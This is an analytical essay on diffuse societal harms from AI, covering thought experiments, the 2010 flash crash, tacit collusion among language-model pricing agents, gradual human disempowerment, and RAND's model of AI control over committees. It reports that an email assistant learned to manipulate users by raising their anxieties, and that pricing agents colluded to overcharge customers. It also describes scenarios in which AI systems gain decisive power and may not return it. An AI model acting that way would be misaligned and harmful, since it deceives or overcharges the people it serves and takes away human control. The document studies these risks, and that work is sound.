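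A company tests an advice chatbot in a six-month trial. Users say that talking to it about stress helps them a lot, and almost none regret it. The company then releases a free version, and more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The chatbot often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. People who think of quitting a job usually drop the idea, but now their friends are thinking of quitting too, and whole groups leave work or college together. The company missed this effect because the trial did not recruit groups of friends.

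A lottery among individual applicants, like the one described earlier for testing career advice, could also miss it. Researchers could instead assign the chatbot by friend group, giving it to one member of some groups and to every member of others. Suppose 2% of users quit when they are the only one in their group with the chatbot, and 6% quit when all their friends have it. The extra four percentage points would come from friends influencing each other. If the two rates were equal, friends would not be having this effect, however many people quit. Critch and Russell conclude that an AI system should behave differently depending on how many copies are running. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives them a relaxing walk, but a million copies doing the same would produce a terrible crowd.

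In the email helper scenario, a company expects its software to have a large impact but cause no serious harm. The software drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each is a good idea. It learns from whether the user sends the draft. Users send more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous, for example by warning that a friend might take offence. The software therefore gives more such warnings, and over several years many people become secretive, easily offended and distrustful.

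This mechanism has three links, and researchers could test each one. If the mechanism is real, users will send more drafts after a worrying explanation than after a neutral one, the share of worrying explanations will rise as the software learns, and people randomly given the helper will become more distrustful than people without it. If researchers found only the first two, the product would be manipulative but would not have changed how people felt about each other. In the story, the makers measured only how much people used the product, and they wish they had asked users how they were feeling about their email.

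In one example, a firm uses an automated system for A/B testing, which means showing different versions of a product to different users and keeping the version that does better. The system finds that the firm gains users when its users create problems for each other that only the firm's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the strategy is profitable and there never seems to be a convenient time to change it. An outside auditor finds no fault because nobody can interpret the system.

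The firm's A/B test records could reveal the mechanism, because the tests are randomised experiments. An auditor would check whether the versions the system kept caused more trouble for users' contacts than the ones it rejected. This would require data on those contacts, which a firm that tracks only growth may not have collected, but the auditor wouldn't need to explain how the system works inside. To distinguish willful indifference from an honest mistake, the auditor would also need dated emails showing whether managers understood the complaints before they decided to carry on.

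### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Critch and Russell also give a real example of diffuse responsibility, the "flash crash" of 2010. In their one-paragraph account, interactions between many companies' stock trading algorithms took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, and humans then intervened and reversed the damage. The official investigation supports only part of this account.

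According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, one very large sale triggered the fall. Worries about European debt had already made prices volatile and buyers scarce that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

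High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly, bought many of the contracts and then began to resell them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

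So one party at the start was identifiable. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which reprints most of the official summary, quotes a New York Times article that names the seller as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed had chosen its settings. Within the previous year, the same seller had made a sale at least as large, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. Market conditions differed, but the comparison suggests that one firm's settings mattered a great deal.

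In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. Economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

The fall was still partly structural. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trading records of every account in that futures market. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the fall as on the previous three days. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so although their programs had not malfunctioned, they could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts at that speed.

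Critch and Russell's account fits the next stage better. When prices plunged, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had a good reason to pause, but the combined pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. A few trades went through at a penny a share, and others at $100,000.

The fall in the futures market also stopped without human intervention. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. People did help individual shares recover, and the exchanges later agreed with the industry's own regulator to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Sales at half the 2:40 price did not meet that threshold, so they were not cancelled.

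Firms that paused trading separately made the shortage of buyers worse, while a single pause for everyone gave buyers time to return. This supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view that some risks call for a coordinated remedy. The shared pause worked before anybody knew who had started the selling.

### Pricing algorithms

Pricing software is easier to study because researchers can run a simulated market as often as they like. Companies that agree to keep prices high usually break competition law. But they may not need an agreement if each expects the others to match a price cut, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) notes that competition law may not cover it, because it targets agreements between people.

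In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action brings the highest reward, could arrive at prices above the competitive level (recounted in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached high prices and profits on their own. Seemingly innocuous phrases in their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went, partly because of a concern about price wars.

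Even agents that run on a small model can collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found collusion among agents using an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers first told the agents that prices should be around the competitive level, so any collusion would have to develop during play, and then ran the market for 300 rounds. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided up the market.

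But the collusion can be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) rates it as high among two agents (+22%) and three (+36%), medium among four (+11%) and low among five (+3%). These agents were patient, meaning they gave weight to future profits. Short-sighted agents priced competitively. When the researchers paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds because the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's cooperative pricing. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, high prices in a two-seller market are not very structural, since replacing one seller's software can end them.

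*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with default instructions priced erratically and colluded only on average. After an automatic process had improved their instructions over several rounds, they held prices steady, even in markets they had not seen before. A company that optimises its software this way might get more reliable collusion without asking for it.

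*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* defines collusion by how an agent would react if another undercut it, because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Its audit includes agents that cannot collude, to show what prices look like without strategy, and agents known to punish undercutting, to check that the method detects them. The researchers also change the currency. If agents are responding to each other, prices should rise or fall in proportion. If prices don't, the agents are probably following a fixed rule. Customers overpay in either case, but a rival could profitably undercut agents that follow a fixed rule, while agents that retaliate can keep prices high for years.

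Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because companies rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, and inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing. In their 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they estimated that adoption raised average profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had only helped each station predict demand, stations with no competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, though the researchers could not inspect the programs to check whether they retaliated against price cuts.

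Responsibility is more diffuse here than in the crash. A station owner who tells a program to earn as much as possible has not told it to collude, and the program may raise prices only if a neighbouring station uses one too. But once the owner notices the extra profit and understands where it comes from, that excuse no longer holds, and the harm looks more like what Critch and Russell call willful indifference.

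### A score for misalignment among many agents

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of misalignment in a population that may include both people and AI systems. The score for a single issue is the probability that two members picked at random have conflicting goals.

Suppose 100 people must decide whether to build a swimming pool, with 60 in favour and 40 against. Nobody is undecided, and the two goals exclude each other. The score is twice the product of the two group sizes, divided by the number of ways to pick one person and then another:

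2 × 60 × 40 / (100 × 99) = 4,800 / 9,900 ≈ 0.485

In a very large population with the same 60 to 40 split, the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. An even split among 100 people gives about 0.505, and a 90 to 10 split gives 0.18. More options allow more conflict: with four equally popular and incompatible goals, the score approaches 0.75 as the population grows.

Kierans and colleagues also allow for partial conflict and for how much people care. Each member gives the issue a weight between 0 and 1, and each conflicting pair counts in proportion to the square root of the product of the two members' weights. If the 60 supporters care fully (1) and the 40 opponents care little (0.25), each conflicting pair counts half as much, and the score falls to about 0.24.

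They apply the method to a shop, a customer and the shop's recommendation system. The score is 0.09 for groceries, where all three mostly want the same thing, and 0.42 for household goods, where the system promotes impulse purchases that the customer wants to avoid. The example shows that the same system can serve someone well in one area and badly in another. But the degrees of conflict used in the calculation are illustrative, so the scores are not findings about real shops.

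Conflict measured this way isn't necessarily harmful, since the 100 people might vote, build the pool and remain friends. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power, describes a single moment and doesn't address whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. The model can also miss harm when everyone agrees. If an advice bot persuaded all the young people in a town to drop out of college, their conflict score on that issue would be zero.

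Power matters especially in the pricing case. In a market with two sellers who want high prices and 98 customers who want low ones, the score is 2 × 2 × 98 / 9,900, or about 0.04. That suggests very little misalignment, even though the two sellers could together overcharge everyone else. The score would stay the same if they began to collude, because nobody's goals would have changed.

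## The argument that people lose influence gradually

The sellers in that market need the 98 customers' money, and if prices rise far enough, people buy less. The score also leaves out this protection. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that much of people's influence over society comes from being needed in this way, and that AI could take it away. Under their gradual disempowerment hypothesis, this could happen without any AI system plotting to seize power. Altman's account of an accidental takeover, in which society drifts because it relies on advice it can't understand, is a short version of the same idea.

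The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
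4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, especially at the same time, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies people's preferences. They claim only that something currently stops institutions from ignoring people altogether, not that those institutions are just.

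### Why institutions serve the people they need

Most of the argument depends on the second half of claim 2. The influence people have because others cannot do without them is harder to notice than votes, strikes and boycotts, since no society has ever lacked it.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply mostly out of self-interest, because the customer can pay. She can pay mostly because she also does work that somebody wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

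A government funded by its citizens' taxes similarly has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, and this limits even dictators. Automated forces would not refuse, and a government funded by the profits of AI companies would lose less revenue if its citizens became poorer. Culture also depends on people to hold ideas and pass them on. A belief that ruins every community that adopts it tends to die out with those communities, but it might survive if AI systems could spread it among themselves.

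The best historical evidence that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. Such governments often have less reason to listen to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a state depended on its people can survive after that dependence weakens. Norway is an imperfect test, since its government still taxes wages and its economy still needs workers.

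Dependence on people's labour has also often failed to protect them. Plantation owners relied completely on enslaved workers, who had very little influence over how they lived. A more convincing claim is only that a system that needs people has to keep enough of them alive and able to work. Conversely, many states look after pensioners well without needing their labour. Perhaps voting is enough to protect pensioners, but they also have working children, and workers expect to retire one day. It is therefore hard to find the kind of group the hypothesis is about, which has votes but whose welfare no useful worker cares about.

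Earlier machines automated narrow tasks, so they did not put people in this position, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. AI could take over that judgement as well, leaving fewer kinds of work for people to move into. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, as in the "production web" story. The change can also begin before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need AI sooner.

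### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence and still become richer. Suppose households account for 70% of spending in an economy, and AI then makes the economy 20 times larger while household spending only doubles. Households can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen to 7%. Companies then have far more reason to make products for automated businesses than for families. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their most extreme version, nearly all economic activity serves the operations of AI systems, while people live comfortably on welfare payments or income from shares.

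In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. Households that account for 7% of spending would have to compete with automated businesses for land, energy and raw materials. If these prices rose tenfold, a doubled income would buy much less food and housing, though entertainment might be almost free.

People could lose influence over culture and the state in similar ways. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. In politics, people might keep voting while the politicians they elect ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Political disempowerment would become absolute if citizens could no longer understand the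 law without an AI's help, or if the state began to treat human decisions as a security risk.

Whether relative disempowerment is a harm depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to its own ends. Many people might accept that loss in exchange for twice the income. Korinek and Balwit count an outcome as a social misalignment only if it contradicts something people generally agree on, and it's not obvious that relative disempowerment would qualify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that judging such a case requires deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

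The same paper separates dependence from disempowerment, since dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Claim 6 needs both conditions. A country that relies on AI for its tax system but could rebuild a human tax office in two years is dependent but not permanently disempowered.

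### Why the three systems could fail together

An obvious reply is that the economy, culture and the state keep each other in check. If companies stop paying wages, for example, governments can tax them and give the money to citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the influence works in both directions. Governments regulate companies, but companies also lobby governments, and the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. The connection between two systems does not inherently favour people's interests. A company that no longer needs workers has more money to spend on politics than before.

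They also argue that people can lose influence over the state when they rely on it to protect them from the effects of AI. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the government, which no longer needs their taxes. Their income is secure only while the government chooses to keep paying, and they have lost one way to influence that choice. Asking the state to protect culture from harmful AI content has a similar effect, because it gives the government power over what people read and hear.

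Finally, companies want cheaper work, governments fear falling behind their rivals, and lonely people want company, so each has a reason to use more AI, though none of them plans the overall result. This makes it plausible that all three systems would change in the same period, but it doesn't show that they would all change for the worse or at a similar speed. The payments example is the strongest part of the case because it describes a definite mechanism, but even there a country could give its citizens shares in AI companies instead of a monthly payment. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who warns that England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Some sociologists doubt that institutions would be this passive.

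### Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) had already contrasted two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe. In the "decisive" hypothesis, a single event, such as the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is a comparable case, since it results from many emissions that each have little effect.

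Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust what they see or hear cannot agree on a response, and riots and then wars follow.

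Both accounts explain how harms that each look manageable could end in catastrophe, but they describe different paths to it. In Kasirzadeh's account, the world becomes visibly fragile before it collapses. In the relative version of gradual disempowerment, crime may fall and the economy may boom, so the usual signs of trouble would be missing. Much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's account is also intended, because it depends heavily on criminals, terrorists and governments that spy on their citizens, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone to behave worse than people already do.

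Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread to the whole world, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

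Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, in which different bodies watch different sectors and share their findings, and proposes simulations to refine the hypothesis. The paper does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. Without them, the hypothesis is hard to test, because a quiet decade would count as a period when harm was building up, while a bad decade would also count as support. A more testable version would predict that societies that use AI more heavily take longer to recover from shocks of a given size, such as a blackout or a bank failure.

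### The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring people's influence directly, starting with AI's share of GDP. They want national accounts to treat AI as a separate category alongside labour and capital. Official US statistics don't yet do this. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that AI activity is counted within broader categories such as software, semiconductors and IT services, and that it is often impossible to tell which services include AI.

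*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that America's "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy, and that it is growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjustment for quality. Most of that growth comes from each dollar buying more. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, finds that spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% because data centres expanded, chips improved and algorithms became more efficient. AI's share of influence is still small if influence depends on money, but it could be growing very fast if influence depends on how much thinking machines do.

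Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimated that spending on AI added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. The estimate includes spending on data centres and power infrastructure, so it doesn't measure how much AI decides. In June, Arora (2026), the director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, announced that the bureau would publish experimental statistics that year on the size of the AI economy.

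Even a perfect figure for AI production could fail to show the change that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Suppose a law firm replaces $50,000 of salaries with an AI service that costs $1,000, and charges its clients the same as before. AI production rises by $1,000, and the firm's profit rises by $49,000. Almost all the money that used to go to workers now appears in the accounts as a return on capital. Labour's share of GDP, which statisticians already publish, would reflect the full $50,000. But that share also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in monopoly profits, so it needs to be read alongside other evidence, perhaps employment in the jobs most exposed to AI.

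Kulveit and colleagues propose three more indicators but give no current values, and each needs a tighter definition. One is the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. If a board approves a merger that an AI chose, valued and negotiated, the minutes will record a human decision. Researchers who count signatures will therefore find that people make every decision, though they may find that AI systems do if they trace where each plan came from.

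Another measure is the share of widely consumed content that people primarily create. Counting only widely consumed content makes sense, because even a million AI-made videos have little effect on culture if nobody watches them. But a journalist may write an article from an AI's outline and then have an AI edit it, so researchers would need a rule for classifying mixed work. They would also need to find out how each piece was made, which they often can't tell from the finished work.

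The last indicator is the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. Anyone can count the words, exceptions and cross-references in published statutes. But tax law was hard to read before chatbots existed, so a rise in complexity would not by itself point to AI. AI could also make complicated laws easier for citizens to use by explaining them, so the indicator could get worse while people's position improved.

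### Why more use of AI need not mean less influence

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If programmers let AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be building things they could never have built before. The percentage of code that AI writes is the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues include this problem in their list of research questions, asking how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement.

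The post suggests several ways to interpret adoption figures. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given job, or ask them whether they feel disempowered. They could test whether users can predict what the system will do. For example, an artist who can produce the image she has in mind has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result. Researchers could also send human overseers AI decisions that contain deliberate mistakes, to see whether they are only rubber-stamping. This test seems the most useful, because it does not rely on people's own view of how independent they are. A reply to the post points out that it would mainly catch the failures testers expect, and that overseers sometimes see a problem and do nothing because they fear legal liability.

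The post also recommends formal measures of empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a measure of how well a person's actions predict what happens next. Suppose someone sets a light switch to on or off equally often. If the light always matches her choice, her empowerment is 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If an AI assistant overrides her at random so that the light matches her choice only 75% of the time, her empowerment falls to about 0.19 bits. If the assistant ignores her, it is zero. The light may still be on half the time, so a measure based only on which states can occur would not change.

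A person can score high on a measure of empowerment and still be unable to get what they want. The forum post gives the example of an AI that hands you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do. Your choices would have enormous effects, but you would not know which button to press.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses an index equal to what a person could have achieved without the AI minus what she can expect to achieve as she keeps taking its advice, both judged by the goals she started with. If she could have scored 10 alone and can expect 7 with the AI, the index is 3. If good advice takes her to 12, the index is −2, and she is better off. The index therefore distinguishes helpful advice from harmful advice, which adoption figures cannot do. Using it requires an estimate of how well she would have done alone. The paper also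 does not cover the case where advice changes her goals, leaving it for later work, and that may be the most common worry about advice from AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, treats deference to an AI's advice as harmless unless it leads to problems such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't the person's own. It connects this to the gradual loss of human influence through competition. If teams of people and AI work faster than people alone, they may take over the work that matters most, even if what they produce reflects people's values less well.

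### The RAND model of who decides

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within the armed forces. Two months earlier, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) had proposed one for group decisions. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at RAND, an American policy research institute, base their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide.

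In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing with each other, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power when any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

They describe three ways people's collective agency can erode. In **human disenfranchisement**, fewer people take part in decisions. In **AI enfranchisement**, AI systems gain decision-making power and effectively become members of the group. In **AI agenda control**, people still choose, but AI influences which options they are offered.

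For example, in a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote. There are ten ways to pick three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions.

Suppose that one member always follows an AI's advice, so her vote is in effect the AI's. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but the AI is in six of them. The other four include only people, since any three of the four independent members can still outvote the other two.

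Suppose instead that three of the five members always follow the same AI. The AI then controls a majority of the votes, so the only minimal decisive coalition consists of the AI alone. The two independent people cannot change any result, even when they agree. Moon and Boudreaux identify this situation, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, as the formal end state of the process.

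The table counts the AI as one decision-maker, however many votes it controls, and adds the case of two followers.

| Members who always follow the AI | Minimal decisive coalitions | Size | Coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Three of size 2, one of size 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the first member starts following the AI, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same and only their composition changes, which is a good reason to use more than one measure. Once a second member follows it, the AI needs only one ally to win, while the three independent members must all agree to defeat it. When a third member follows it, the remaining independent members lose what influence they had left. These three steps would look equal to someone who counted only followers.

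It also matters that the three follow the same AI. If each followed a different one, and the three systems gave unrelated advice, no single system would control the committee. There would again be ten minimal coalitions of three, though each would include at least one AI.

Followers combine the first two pathways, because people keep their seats but AI gains their votes. Under plain disenfranchisement, by contrast, the town might abolish two of the five seats. Any two of the remaining three members could then decide, leaving three minimal coalitions of two people each. Humans would still make every decision, but fewer of them would take part.

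Agenda control is the hardest to detect. Suppose the committee has five independent members, but an AI reduces 40 applications to a shortlist of three. The coalition figures for choices among those three don't change, yet no group of members can choose any of the other 37. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism because people don't know about the options the AI has left out. A useful check would be to show the committee a random sample of rejected applications and see how often it prefers one of them to the shortlisted ones.

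The calculation is simple only because the example states who follows the AI. The minutes of a real meeting would show only that five people voted. Frequent agreement with the AI would be weak evidence that a member simply follows it, since a careful member who receives good advice will also agree often. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. A low override rate is ambiguous for the same reason as frequent agreement. The deliberate-mistake test would help, and so would asking members to write down their opinion before they see the AI's. Boudreaux says he does this himself because he worries he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him. He also feels that AI has increased his agency in many ways.

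The end state may be reversible. The three followers could regain control at the next meeting by thinking for themselves. Boudreaux gives several reasons why a society might not manage this: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. The loss of skills applies most clearly to the committee. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which the committee could test by working without the AI for a month. They also want minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as military operations, and regular records of who belongs to decisive coalitions. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

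The idea of a decisive coalition suits parliaments, boards and courts, which have members and voting rules. It is much harder to define one in a market or a culture, where nobody votes on the result.

The claim about falling reliance on people (claim 3) now has indicators, but only for its first half. Labour's share of GDP, together with estimates of AI production, can show whether the economy relies less on human work, and the RAND measures could show whether people are losing control of a particular committee. Neither can show that the results then drift away from what people want. The proposals include no indicator for the claim that social systems are fairly aligned today (claim 1), and Kulveit and colleagues say that many systems have no outside reference point to measure alignment against. There is also no indicator for the claim that dependence on people helps to keep institutions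 aligned (claim 2), which needs historical comparisons more than a running total. For AI's pursuit of harmful rewards (claim 4), Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing how well models can sway people's emotions, which would measure an ability and not the harm. For the spread of trouble between systems (claim 5), they ask for early warnings of feedback loops but don't specify what to count. The final claim, that people end up permanently disempowered, has a formal end state only for groups with known members and rules, which humanity as a whole is not.

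## Catalogues of societal harms and experts' probabilities for them

Kulveit and colleagues start from one mechanism and ask what harm it could do, while other researchers collect the AI risks that people have already described, sort them into categories, and ask experts how likely and how serious each one is. Companies and governments can't guard against every risk, so a ranked list could help them decide which to address first and notice any they have overlooked.

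Most early lists covered one kind of technology each. In 2022 Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy of the risks of language models to help developers foresee problems. A year later Renee Shelby and colleagues published a taxonomy of harms from algorithmic systems in general. They distinguished between harms that originate in a system's computational components and those that originate in how people deploy it. Other researchers wrote lists for image generators, speech generators and AI agents. Some lists used different names for the same risk, or the same name for different risks. For example, "privacy" could mean that a model shouldn't leak its training data, or that citizens should be free from government surveillance.

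### How researchers compiled the larger lists

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, merged the existing lists into one database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their literature search found 17,288 documents. They screened 7,945 of these and stopped when their software predicted that the rest would add little. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 31 that qualified, bringing the total to 74 frameworks. The team extracted 1,725 risks from them.

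They then classified the risks in two ways. The causal classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether anyone expected the outcome, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. The domain classification sorts risks by the kind of harm into seven domains, such as misinformation and human-computer interaction, and 24 subdomains.

The causal classification doesn't quite isolate the harms that worried Altman. Slattery and colleagues label a risk intentional if it results from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark knowingly allowed polarisation that he never wanted, and it would count as intentional under that rule.

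Broad societal harms are also hard to code. About 14% of the 1,725 entries did not fit the causal classification, in many cases because the original framework gave too little detail about the cause. One entry that was too broad was "damage to political and economic institutions", which seems close to what Altman was worried about. Among the entries that did fit, 21% were coded as "other" because the original framework was unclear about who or what caused the risk, or listed people and AI systems as joint causes.

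The database shows which risks people write about, but not how likely they are. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from interactions between AI agents, a subdomain that includes collusion. Yet researchers have repeatedly produced collusion between pricing agents in experiments, while many risks that appear in more frameworks have not been repeatedly produced in this way.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers only large-scale risks, using the EU AI Act's definition. Three researchers screened 1,781 academic documents and selected 86. From a quick review of these, the team derived 13 categories of systemic risk, including democracy, the economy, warfare, control and irreversible change. They also identified 50 causes of risk, which they call "sources", such as unclear responsibility, opaque neural networks and the cumulative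 effects of many uses of AI.

Uuk and colleagues say they describe how academics characterise these risks and do not judge whether any of them is plausible. An item's inclusion in their list therefore shows only that somebody has written about it. The two projects share authors, including Slattery and Uuk, so similarities between their lists are weak evidence that either is complete.

### Where dependence on chatbots fits

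Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening. After a year he has stopped seeing his friends, and he asks the chatbot to make most of his decisions.

Under Shelby and colleagues' distinction, this harm could have originated in the system's components, in its deployment, or in both. It originated in the components if the developer trained the model to be too agreeable, and in deployment if a company marketed an ordinary model to lonely people as a companion.

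In the MIT repository, his attachment belongs under "overreliance and unsafe use", a subdomain that covers emotional dependence. Once he hands his decisions over to the chatbot, the case also fits the subdomain "loss of human agency and autonomy". The harm occurs after release, but its cause is harder to classify. He chose to keep talking and the chatbot encouraged him, so a coder could reasonably attribute the harm to the man, the AI system or the interaction between them.

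The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues covers only harm on the scale of a society or an economy, so it would not include one widower who had replaced his friends with a chatbot. If millions of people lived like him, the closest category would probably be "irreversible change", which covers lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships. That category would fit less well if people could give up their chatbots and go back to their friends.

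So a regulator using the repository might ask how many users are dependent, while one using the systemic list might ask whether friendships in the country have changed permanently. Those questions need different data, and neither list covers how one condition would lead to the other.

### The missing account of how harm arises

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that this is a general fault. To evaluate a societal impact, researchers need a model of how harm arises when a particular technology interacts with particular people and institutions. Taxonomies rarely make that model explicit.

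Berman and colleagues point out that a separate taxonomy for each technology makes the technology look like the main cause of harm and its developer like the one who should fix it. They invite readers to imagine taxonomies for different social settings instead. One for care homes, for example, might start with staffing. A widower might spend an hour a day with a chatbot in a care home that bought it and then cut its staff, while a man in another home might spend the same time using it to practise English before visiting his grandchildren. A check for heavy use would flag both men, but only the first is losing human company.

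Berman and colleagues also object that a list makes its entries look comparable when some aren't. Suppose a developer finds that a language model works badly in Māori. Collecting more Māori text and speech would improve it, but some Māori communities care more about keeping control of their language data and passing it down the generations than about better language technology. The developer can reduce unequal performance only by making another harm worse. Berman and colleagues say that developers are badly placed to make this decision and that the community should lead it.

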